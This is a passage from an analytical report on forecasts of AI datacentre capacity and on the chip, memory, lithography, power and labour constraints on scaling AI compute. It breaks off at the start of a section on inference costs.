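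The chip scenario uses a forecast of AI chip sales by Bloomberg Intelligence, another Bloomberg research group. Those chips would need 325 GW of new datacentre capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else limited construction, and BloombergNEF assigns 207 GW of that to the United States. BloombergNEF's project-based forecast for the United States is about 144 GW, which is 63 GW lower, because of limits on energy supply. The true gap is wider because the 144 GW includes capacity for all datacentre uses, while the 207 GW covers only AI servers.

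BloombergNEF lists four ways the gap could close. Owners could replace chips sooner and run the new ones on the power the old ones used. More chips could go to other countries, buyers could order fewer, or developers could build faster than ever before.

The chip scenario, which BloombergNEF calls an upper bound, isn't very high for one. Epoch AI's chip data imply that the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will need about 55 GW, including about 25 GW for chips sold this year. To reach the scenario's 325 GW in 2033, buyers would have to add an average of 39 GW a year for the next seven years. If the total kept growing 1.9-fold a year, as it did in 2026, it would pass 325 GW in late 2029.

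### Starting from demand or spending

Consulting firms often start by estimating how much computing customers will want. In 2025 Bain projected that demand for AI computing would grow at more than twice the rate of Moore's law, allowed for more efficient chips, and arrived at 200 GW worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States. It then estimated construction would cost about $500 billion a year. Quartz reports that McKinsey projected 156 GW of AI capacity by 2030, at a cost of $5.2 trillion.

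The main assumption is that customers will want this much computing at a price that covers its cost. Nobody can observe future demand, so forecasts can be too high or too low. Bain's spending figure proved too low within a year. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and expected to spend 75% more, or over $700 billion, in 2026.

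Spending is easier to check than demand, because listed companies publish it. The world's AI capex is close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and $50 billion allows for expensive chips and for money that companies spend on sites that will open later. The calculation is:

- $1,000 billion ÷ $30 billion per GW = 33 GW a year
- $1,000 billion ÷ $50 billion per GW = 20 GW a year

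The property company JLL gives a figure between the two. Its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) estimates that a building costs $11.3 million per megawatt on average and AI equipment up to $25 million, or about $36 billion per gigawatt in all. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 28 GW. An estimate from chip sales, which uses mostly separate data, gives a similar figure of about 25 GW for 2026.

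If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year for the next four years, the world would add 80 to 133 GW of AI capacity to the 45 to 50 GW it has now, for a total of roughly 125 to 185 GW at the end of 2030. McKinsey's 156 GW is in the middle of that range, so reaching it would require no further growth in spending.

This check becomes less reliable over time because companies also spend money replacing worn-out or outdated chips, which adds no gigawatts. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of a site's cost, and much of the capacity that opened in 2025 will need new servers around 2030.

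### Extending the trend in training runs

Epoch AI and EPRI used a different starting point for a joint forecast in 2025, the power that the largest training run draws. Their paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), gives the formula:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Longer runs and more efficient chips both reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year while runs get 1.26 times longer and hardware gets 1.4 times more efficient each year, power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27-fold a year. The power used by the largest runs did grow about 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025.

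The forecast for the years to 2030 assumes that compute will grow 4.2-fold a year but that training runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because many already last more than 100 days. It also assumes that efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year, with the higher figure reflecting a switch to less precise arithmetic. Under these assumptions, power grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest runs in mid-2025 drew 100–150 MW. Starting from 125 MW, four and a half years of growth at the historical rate of 2.2-fold a year gives about 4 GW, and growth at 2.9-fold gives about 15 GW. The published range for 2030 is 4 to 16 GW.

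The formula treats the three rates as independent, but Epoch AI and EPRI acknowledge that they aren't. If runs stop getting longer, developers might compensate with bigger clusters, as the upper end of the range assumes, or accept slower growth in compute. They might also use better chips to train larger models instead of saving power. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model electricity supply. They consider it almost certain that 4-fold growth in compute will slow by the 2030s.

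The forecast has held up so far. It puts the largest training run of 2028 at 1 to 2 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be big enough for that. The lower end of its 2030 range looks more likely than the upper end. Meta has designed its Hyperion campus in Louisiana for 5 GW, but Quartz reports that the first phase, due by 2030, is only 2 GW. A 16 GW run would have to use many sites at once.

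One training run accounts for a small part of the world's capacity, so Epoch AI and EPRI estimated the total separately, from chip production, capital spending and other forecasts. They found that over 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide, and over 50 GW in the United States, was plausible by 2030. They started from 5 GW in the United States in 2025 and assumed that this was half the world's total, which gives 10 GW worldwide. Epoch AI's later work on chip sales gives at least 24 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, which suggests that the starting point was much too low. World capacity is now 45 to 50 GW and would need to grow only about 20% a year to reach 100 GW in 2030.

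### The forecasts side by side

451 Research, part of S&P Global, tracks the power that American utilities supply to datacentres. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives 451 Research's April 2026 forecast of 183 GW in 2030. ABI Research's *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Workload* (2026) forecasts only the capacity that datacentre operators have in active use.

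| Forecaster | Region | Year | Forecast | Sites or work covered | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | US | 2030 | 118 GW | all | installed capacity, IT or facility unclear |
| BloombergNEF | US | 2035 | 194 GW | all | installed capacity, IT or facility unclear |
| 451 Research, in S&P Global | US | 2030 | 183 GW | hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency sites | facility power from the grid |
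| Smith and colleagues | US | 2030 | 148 GW | all | grid connections |
| Epoch AI with EPRI | US | 2030 | over 50 GW | AI | facility power |
| Epoch AI with EPRI | World | 2030 | over 100 GW | AI | facility power |
| McKinsey, in Quartz | World | 2030 | 156 GW | AI | unclear |
| Bain | World | 2030 | 200 GW | computing demand, mainly AI | unclear |
| JLL | World | 2030 | 200 GW | all | unclear |
| IEA, in Tom's Hardware | World | 2030 | 240 GW | all | unclear |
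| Gartner | World | 2030 | 290 GW | all | probably grid connections |
| ABI Research | World | 2035 | 147 GW | all, including 95 GW for AI | IT power in active use |

Some forecasters publish electricity use, which gives average power draw but not capacity. The IEA expects datacentres worldwide to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of 114 GW, or 48% of the 240 GW capacity in the table. BloombergNEF's November study forecasts 2,354 TWh in 2035, an average of 269 GW.

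ABI Research's 147 GW for 2035 and Gartner's 290 GW for 2030 seem impossible to reconcile, since the later year has half the capacity. But the two also disagree about 2025, where ABI Research has 24 GW and Gartner 104 GW. Gartner's energy figures imply that all the world's servers drew an average of 33 GW in 2025, before cooling and other overheads. ABI Research counts only IT power in active use, and its figure comes from a forecast of cloud providers' capacity, so it probably leaves out the datacentres that other companies run for themselves. That could explain the remaining difference, though 24 GW still looks low when AI chips alone needed about that much facility power. The expected growth is similar, at 23% a year for Gartner and 20% for ABI Research between its first and last years. (ABI Research itself gives 23.8%, which does not fit its own endpoints.)

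The American forecasts from 451 Research and BloombergNEF, 183 and 118 GW, also differ mainly in what they count. 451 Research's figure for 2025 is 64 GW, a third more than the 48 GW implied by BloombergNEF's growth figures. That figure includes cryptocurrency mines, which Rosenberg and colleagues estimate made up about half of datacentre peak demand in Texas in 2025. If 451 Research's total grew at BloombergNEF's rate, about 20% a year, it would reach 158 GW in 2030. The higher starting figure therefore accounts for about 40 GW of the 65 GW gap, and faster expected growth for the other 25 GW.

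JLL and Gartner do disagree about future growth. Both put 2025 capacity slightly above 100 GW, but JLL forecasts another 97 GW by 2030 and Gartner another 186 GW. JLL's figure looks too low. JLL expects the new capacity to cost up to $3 trillion over five years, but at the current rate the world would spend that much on AI alone in three. If JLL counts IT power, AI sites opening at the 2026 pace would account for all 97 GW, leaving none for other datacentres.

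### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of datacentre electricity use have a poor record. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021 and found only two reliable sources. Many of the worst estimates multiplied the energy of one task by growth in internet use, and were far too high because they ignored improvements in efficiency.

Since 2025 the errors have mostly gone the other way.

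| Forecaster | Quantity | First figure | Second figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research | US grid power in 2030 | 117 GW (June 2025) | 134 GW (September 2025) | 183 GW (April 2026) |
| BloombergNEF | US capacity in 2035 | about 78 GW (spring 2025) | 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) |
| IEA | world electricity use in 2030 | 945 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (April 2026) | 1,000 TWh (November 2026) |

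Forecasts are sometimes revised upwards because they undercounted existing capacity, as 451 Research's did in 2025. In June, it expected American datacentres to need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year, up from 47.4 GW in 2024 (S&P Global, 2025). In September, it raised the forecast to 61.8 GW, according to a later S&P Global report (2025). The outcome was 64.4 GW, which it described as 25% more than in 2024, so it must have raised its 2024 count to about 51.5 GW. About 4 GW of the June forecast's 6 GW error was therefore capacity that already existed when 451 Research made the forecast.

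It also raised its forecast of growth in grid power, from 15% a year until 2030 in the June 2025 forecast to 23% a year in the April 2026 one. Chris Taylor, who runs the battery company GridStor and would profit from more datacentres, told S&P Global that he expects slower growth than 23%.

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 rose about 2.5-fold in little more than a year. The first increase was 36% in seven months, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range for 2030 that is 60% higher than the one EPRI published in 2024.

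The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that its forecast stayed close to the previous year's, despite a jump in investment, because of shortages in energy and technology supply chains. Datacentre electricity consumption rose 17% in 2025, slightly faster than the 14% a year needed to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, as reported in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. One year is too short to tell whether the IEA was right to keep its forecast steady while forecasts generally rose.

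Some utilities have lowered their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues mention overestimates by ERCOT and by AEP, the parent company of Ohio Power, which halved its forecast. Grid Strategies, a power-industry consultancy, compared American utilities' forecasts with market analysts' reports in its *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) and estimated that the utilities overstated datacentre demand by roughly 25 GW. Since then, BloombergNEF has raised its forecast for 2030 by 40 GW and 451 Research has raised its by 49 GW, so the same comparison might now show no overstatement.

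### Why forecasts rose while announcements still overstate

A forecast built from a project list rises whenever companies announce more projects, and they have announced many. The new projects are also bigger. Almost a quarter of the nearly 150 projects that BloombergNEF added to its list in the year to December 2025 were larger than 500 MW, more than double the share a year earlier. Forecasters could correct for this by estimating how many future projects are missing from the list, but that estimate would be a guess, and it would affect the forecast more than the list does.

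Forecasts based on chips or spending rose because companies kept raising their budgets. Most forecasters also assume that growth will slow, which is sensible over ten years but made their figures too low in each of the last few years.

Developers won't necessarily build most of what they announce. In the year to July 2025, American capacity under construction or in planning grew by 113 GW, according to the database that Rosenberg and colleagues used, while capacity in operation grew by 13 GW. The IEA says that planned datacentres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids can now supply at their peak, and that not all of them will go ahead.

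An announcement usually gives the size of the finished campus, which may be a decade away or may never be built. Local opposition is a growing cause of delay. S&P Global cites an estimate by Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, that opposition blocked or delayed American projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025.

A cancellation does not always remove capacity. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand their Abilene site, and Meta was soon in talks to take over the space. Anyone who counts announcements by tenant would record a loss and then a new project, although the building is the same.

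### What the forecasts imply for compute

Most of these forecasts imply little growth in the rate of construction. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. Spread over four years, that is about 22 GW of AI capacity a year, slightly less than the 25 GW that chip sales imply for 2026. BloombergNEF's forecast for the United States is similarly flat, at 14 to 15 GW a year.

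If datacentre construction continued at a constant rate, spending would stay roughly flat, and the world's installed compute would still grow about seven-fold in four years. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would grow 46-fold over the same period.

If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, sustaining that faster growth would require about 600 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2030. That is about twice Gartner's forecast for datacentres of every kind, the highest in the table. Recent growth in compute can therefore last until 2030 only if every one of these forecasts is far too low, or if chips improve much faster than they have.

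## Whether enough chips, memory and power can be supplied

Whether the world could reach 600 GW of AI datacentres by 2030 depends partly on how many chips manufacturers can make and how much electricity datacentre owners can find. In 2024 Epoch AI studied in detail whether these physical limits would allow training compute to keep growing about four-fold a year, its rate at the time, until the end of the decade. Epoch AI left aside whether anyone would pay for that growth.

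### Four constraints, as they looked in 2024

If training compute kept growing four-fold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exceeding GPT-4 in compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by then.

| Constraint | What one developer might secure by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
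| Power | 2–45 GW, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Signal delay | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Signal delay matters because training is partly sequential. Each batch of text passes through the model's layers in order and then back, and the next batch can't start until this is done. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model little.

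Spreading a training run over distant sites adds to the delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of American datacentres, and each update to the model needs two trips, so a 300-day run allows about 240 million updates. If each update covers 60 million tokens, the run can still reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 300 times the trend. Cable capacity is a tighter limit. With one current network switch at each site, a run could reach only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so developers would have to install many switches and fibres in parallel. Epoch AI considered this simple engineering, and cheap compared with the chips.

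Power was the tightest constraint. American datacentres had about 40 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI expected to grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-equipped company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, to one training run. That would be enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would need about 6 GW.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, and that power would limit scaling first, followed by chips. But the low ends of its ranges for power, chips and data all fall short of that amount.

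Power has since been much easier to find than Epoch AI assumed. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks datacentres and chip factories, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that more than 70% of AI datacentres were in America. If the same share applies to power, America has 32 to 35 GW of the world's 45 to 50 GW, and reached Epoch AI's 2030 figure about four years early. AI companies built faster than the utility and analyst forecasts that Epoch AI had deliberately treated as a limit.

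Chip supply has grown quickly too. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one laboratory can get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers have to make about 100 million in total. They had made about 20 million by the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates they will pass 100 million in 2027.

Less has changed for the other two constraints, data and delay. Epoch AI still expects other kinds of data to make up for any shortage of public text. Even if the largest runs grew five-fold a year, they would not reach the bottom of the range for the delay limit until about 2031.

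### From packaging to memory

An AI chip has three main parts, and a shortage of any one holds up the finished product. Logic dies do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked DRAM chips, holds the data and feeds it to the logic. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which carries far more connections than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC makes nearly all the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

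Packaging ran short first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the four main American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded from roughly 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023 to about 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. It had planned to grow 60% a year but grew nearly 90% in 2025, and the shortage eased.

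Memory became the main limit during 2025, as the four designers moved to chips that carry more of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. In the second half of the year the designers bought almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory, even though American export controls had just shut out Chinese buyers, who had been buying a lot of it. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

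Epoch AI found that, across 2025, the four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production that year.

The shares alone don't prove a shortage. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI, so AI designers would take most of the supply even if it were plentiful. The figures are also estimates, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and chip designers don't publish unit sales. There is better evidence of a memory shortage. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them.

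Rental prices for old chips also suggest a shortage. According to Patel, an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the datacentre. Newer chips do several times as much work for a modestly higher price, so the rent on an H100 should have fallen to about $1 an hour by 2026. Instead, some AI laboratories have signed two- and three-year contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

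Advanced logic was easier to get in 2025 because phone and computer makers used most of it, and AI companies could outbid them. It is becoming harder to get. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which follow the GB200 generation, use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and Patel says Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer. When Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

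### Why more memory takes years

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Patel says AI demand took about a year to show up in memory prices, and the companies took another three to six months to start building again. A new factory takes about two years, so he expects little new space for equipment until late 2027 or 2028. Micron's schedule fits this. According to upcurious's *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, its new Idaho factory should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and a site in Taiwan should start adding significantly to supply in the 2028 financial year. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

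In the meantime, AI can take memory from other products. More than half of all memory goes into consumer devices, and the price of the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone has risen from about $50 to about $150. SemiAnalysis expects phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, mostly because makers of cheap phones can't absorb the cost. But high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so AI gains only one gigabyte for every three or four that phone buyers give up.

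AI chips could in principle use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory, but its bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the logic, is so low that the chip would be idle most of the time. Memory connects along the edge of a chip, where space is limited. In about 13 millimetres of edge, a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory transfers 2,048 bits at a time, 10 billion times a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory in the same space transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, between a fortieth and a twentieth as much.

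A customer who didn't mind waiting might accept that. Patel doubts that many would, because the people who pay most for AI also want quick answers. He estimates that Anthropic could already offer Opus 4.6 at between a fifth and a quarter of its current price by running it at half speed, but it has not done so.

### The ceiling from lithography machines

Patel expects the tightest limit on supply to shift again by 2028 or 2029, to the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for $300–400 million each. The machine projects a stencil's pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, printing one layer of the circuit at a time. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 printed layers, about 20 of them with EUV.

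From this he works out how many gigawatts of chips the world could make in 2030:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory.
2. The 3-nanometre wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV exposures. The others bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 590,000 exposures a year.
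4. A gigawatt therefore takes 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 machines working for a year, which he rounds to 3.5.
5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, so the total reaches about 700.
6. If all 700 worked on AI chips, they could make 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW of chips a year.

These are gigawatts of IT power, so datacentres would need 240 to 260 GW of facility power to run a year's output.

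The ceiling on AI chip production is close to what current growth would require. Reaching 600 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 280 GW of facility power that year, or roughly 210 GW of IT power. On Patel's figures, that would take every EUV machine in the world all year, leaving none to make chips for phones, computers or ordinary servers. He doesn't expect that to happen. Today's machines could make about 80 GW of Rubin chips a year, and AI chip sales in 2026 come to about 20 GW of IT power, so AI probably uses about a quarter of the world's EUV capacity now.

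Sam Altman has said he wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That is 52 GW a year, about a quarter of the ceiling, so four companies with the same plan would use all of it.

### What could raise the ceiling

**ASML's output.** ASML has raised its production plans since Patel spoke. In July, ASML (2026) said it would make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and might add another 30% in 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. By October, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML thought even this would fall short of demand and was looking for ways to make more.

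If ASML's output stays at 110 machines a year after 2028, chipmakers will have about 755 machines at the end of 2030, enough for 215 GW of chips a year. If output keeps growing 30% a year, they will have about 865, enough for nearly 250 GW. The faster growth raises the ceiling by only about 15% because machines that already exist or are due by 2028 make up most of the total. Machines delivered late in 2030 will contribute little that year, since customers need many months to reassemble and test them.

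ASML can't easily double production. Its machines make their light by hitting each droplet of molten tin three times with a laser, then direct it with about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these mirrors, and new staff take years to train. The machines also have moving parts the size of a wafer that must line up within a nanometre or so. Suppliers have been through earlier slumps, so they are slow to believe forecasts of rapid growth.

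**Faster machines.** The assumption of 75 wafers an hour matters most. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour and its successor, due in 2027, at 260. At 230 an hour, 700 machines could make more than 600 GW of chips a year.

Patel's figure is probably much closer to actual practice than the rated speed, which assumes good conditions, and many of the machines in use are older and slower. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers in a year, which would take about 67 million exposures at 20 per wafer. At Patel's speed, 275 machines could make about 160 million exposures a year, which leaves a reasonable amount for memory and other work. At the rated speed they could make about 500 million, and chipmakers would have no reason to queue for more machines.

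But machines will get faster, which Patel left out to keep the calculation simple. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports that a brighter light source should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220 now. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. If the average working speed also rose by half, the ceiling would be about 300 GW a year with Patel's count of machines, and AI could reach 210 GW with about 70% of them.

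Asked why chipmakers couldn't use their 7-nanometre factories, which rely mostly on older machines, Patel said that comparing arithmetic speeds understates how far chips made there lag newer ones. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nanometres, does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell chip (the GB200 generation), and some of that gap comes from design. But large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less on each chip, so more data has to take the slower routes. When serving two large open models at 100 tokens a second, a Blackwell chip does about 20 times as much work as an H100, though both are made with the same family of processes.

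Patel thinks companies might use the old factories anyway if compute becomes valuable enough. Chips from those factories would draw more power for the same work, so measuring the extra supply in gigawatts would overstate the useful compute it adds.

AI chips now use about one watt per square millimetre of silicon. Doubling that would double the gigawatts of chips each machine could produce, and so raise the ceiling, but Patel thinks it might raise performance by only 20%.

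New technology could add supply. Memory makers hope to have three-dimensional DRAM by about 2030, which would give far more memory for each lithography exposure. Some companies are trying to make the light used in lithography with particle accelerators. China could also add supply. Patel is confident that it will make its own older types of lithography machine by 2030, but expects its EUV machines to be working by then but not yet in mass production. ASML took five to seven years to go from working EUV machines to mass production.

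### Whether power can keep up

Patel thinks power is a solvable problem, mainly because there are many ways to generate electricity but no substitute for EUV machines. Three companies make the largest and most efficient gas turbines, and together they could produce about 60 GW a year. If they have sold out, a datacentre owner can buy turbines adapted from aircraft engines, piston engines from any of about ten manufacturers, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Nebius, a cloud company, runs ship engines at a Microsoft datacentre in New Jersey. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-fuelled equipment, whose datacentre orders total hundreds of gigawatts.

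These options cost more, but power is a small part of the total cost. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives cost up to $3,500. A gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.3 GW of facility power, so the difference is at most about $2.6 billion. A gigawatt of compute rents for $10–13 billion a year, so opening about three months earlier earns back the difference.

Patel also sees spare capacity on the grid. Utilities build enough to meet demand on the hottest days, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the year. He thinks datacentres could use another 20% of the American grid, about 200 GW, if batteries or standby plants covered the peaks, although the regulations would be difficult. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, the United States had about 1,200 GW of generating capacity in 2023 and produced an average of 477 GW, though some of that capacity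 is wind and solar plants that can't run on demand.

BloombergNEF is more cautious. If grid connections stay at their record pace of 10 GW a year, datacentre owners will need to build 48 GW of on-site gas generation by 2035 to meet BloombergNEF's forecast of 194 GW. They have announced 124 GW, but it could find a target opening date for only about 69 GW (56%).

That is enough for the main forecast but not for BloombergNEF's scenario based on chip sales, which has 63 GW more American capacity by 2033. Adding that to the on-site gas in the main forecast gives about 110 GW, well above the 69 GW of projects with dates, and BloombergNEF doesn't think credible projects would cover it. The scenario would need either much faster growth in grid supply or most of the speculative projects as well.

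Patel expects about half of the capacity that opens at the end of the decade to generate its own power, and BloombergNEF's figures imply that about a third of growth until 2035 will, so the two views are closer than they sound. They disagree more about how much owners will build in total. Patel says that America is adding about 20 GW of IT power in 2026, while BloombergNEF's forecast averages about 14 GW a year. Chip sales imply about 25 GW of facility power worldwide this year, and 70% of that is 17 or 18 GW, which falls between the two figures.

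Patel's evidence supports growth of tens of gigawatts a year, but not the 200 GW a year of his own chip ceiling. By his allowances for cooling, maintenance and spare capacity, 200 GW of IT power needs more than 300 GW of generators, and owners would need that many again the next year. The 200 GW of slack on the American grid can be used only once, and the hundreds of gigawatts of orders are for several years of construction.

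America has also built power plants quickly in the past. It added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. If owners matched that pace for datacentres alone, and the grid kept connecting 10 GW a year, America could add about 35 GW of facility power annually, twice what chip sales imply for 2026.

### Transformers, workers and permits

Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building a power plant. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that American developers usually needed about ten years to complete a transmission line, that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and that a new transformer could take two years to arrive. A gas or solar plant took less than two years to build. On-site generation avoids the first two delays, so owners pay extra for it. But a gas plant still needs a pipeline, and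 the head of NextEra, America's largest utility company, named pipelines as a likely obstacle.

Workers are scarce as well. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW campus at Abilene. At that rate, building the 14 GW a year that BloombergNEF forecasts would take nearly 60,000 people, and 100 GW a year would take over 400,000. America has about 800,000 electricians, and most of them have other work. Patel calls labour a huge constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple.

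He also expects factories, mostly in Asia, to do more of the assembly. They could ship whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and network cables already in place, leaving less work for electricians and plumbers on site. Companies that try this early risk delays while they learn, but those that wait will have trouble finding workers.

Permits are a bigger obstacle in some places than others. A site with its own gas engines needs an air pollution permit. xAI had trouble over this in Memphis and built a power plant across the state border. Patel argues that America is large, datacentres take up little land, and builders can move to remote places with lighter rules and house their workers there. Companies are also building quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Local opposition makes building harder and is a growing cause of delay.

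Elon Musk wants to put datacentres in space, where sunlight is plentiful and no building permits are needed, and to launch 100 GW of capacity a year. Patel doesn't expect this to make sense before 2030, because datacentres in space need the same scarce chips as those on the ground. About 15% of Blackwell chips need repair or replacement after installation, which would be much harder in orbit. Testing chips on the ground, packing them and launching them might also take six months, a tenth of their useful life.

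### How much each constraint allows in a year

A shortage raises prices when buyers can outbid other users or switch to something more expensive, but it limits the pace of scaling when more money can't increase supply for several years. The table gives world figures in gigawatts of IT power and US figures in gigawatts of facility power.

| Constraint | Region | Yearly addition | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
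| Advanced packaging | World | at least the present 20 GW | limited the pace until 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | World | about 20 GW in 2026, more as new factories open from 2027–28 | limits the pace |
| EUV machines | World | about 80 GW now and 200–300 GW in 2030, if all serve AI | raises prices now, may limit the pace from 2028 |
| Grid connections | US | 10 GW | limits the pace for sites without their own power |
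| Grid and on-site gas together | US | about 15 GW in BloombergNEF's forecast, perhaps 35 GW at the gas-building pace of the 2000s | raises prices, then limits the pace |
| Workers | US | no fixed number, about 4,200 people per GW | raises prices and delays some sites |

The 20 GW figure for memory is this year's chip sales, which indicate how much memory is available if memory is what limits sales. The figure isn't a hard limit, because memory can still move from phones to AI and chip designers can use it more sparingly.

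The shortages in the next two years will therefore mostly be of chips. Memory makers can't open factories much sooner than planned at any price. Power will delay individual sites and make them more expensive, but owners have enough alternatives to install roughly as many chips as manufacturers can make.

Power could become the tighter limit again later in the decade. If new memory factories and ASML's machines allowed the industry to make enough chips each year to use 100 GW of IT power, America would have to add about 90 GW of facility power a year to keep its present share, more than twice the 35 GW it could add at its best past pace. Solar panels, batteries and fuel cells might fill the gap, or more of the chips could go to other countries. BloombergNEF's forecast and Patel's ceiling could then both be right, because factories could make far more chips than American sites could power.

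After 2030, EUV machines would limit growth even if power were unlimited. Once AI had taken as large a share of them as it could, chip output in gigawatts could grow only as fast as the machines' total capacity. That capacity would grow about 15% a year with 110 new machines annually, or nearly 30% if ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year. If chips also do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, the computing power added annually would grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year, plus whatever faster machines contribute. That is well below the 2.5-fold growth in sales since 2024.

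## What the price per token hides about the cost of processing

AI companies earn back the cost of their chips mainly by selling tokens, either by the million or as part of a subscription. Their price lists are public, but they don't show what processing costs. On a single H100, a million tokens can cost 3 cents or 78 cents, depending on which expenses one counts and how busy the chip is. Prices alone therefore can't confirm the argument that processing is getting cheaper as fast as token prices fall, or the argument that prices are so low that the companies must lose money on every request.

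### How a model answers a request

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the input tokens together in one pass and keeps intermediate results for each token in a memory store called the KV cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time, with a separate pass for each, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

In every pass, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory and do about two FLOP of arithmetic per parameter for each token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what this costs. In the simplest case, with one chip and short inputs, the time to write each token is the larger of two quantities:

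- fetching time = size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory speed
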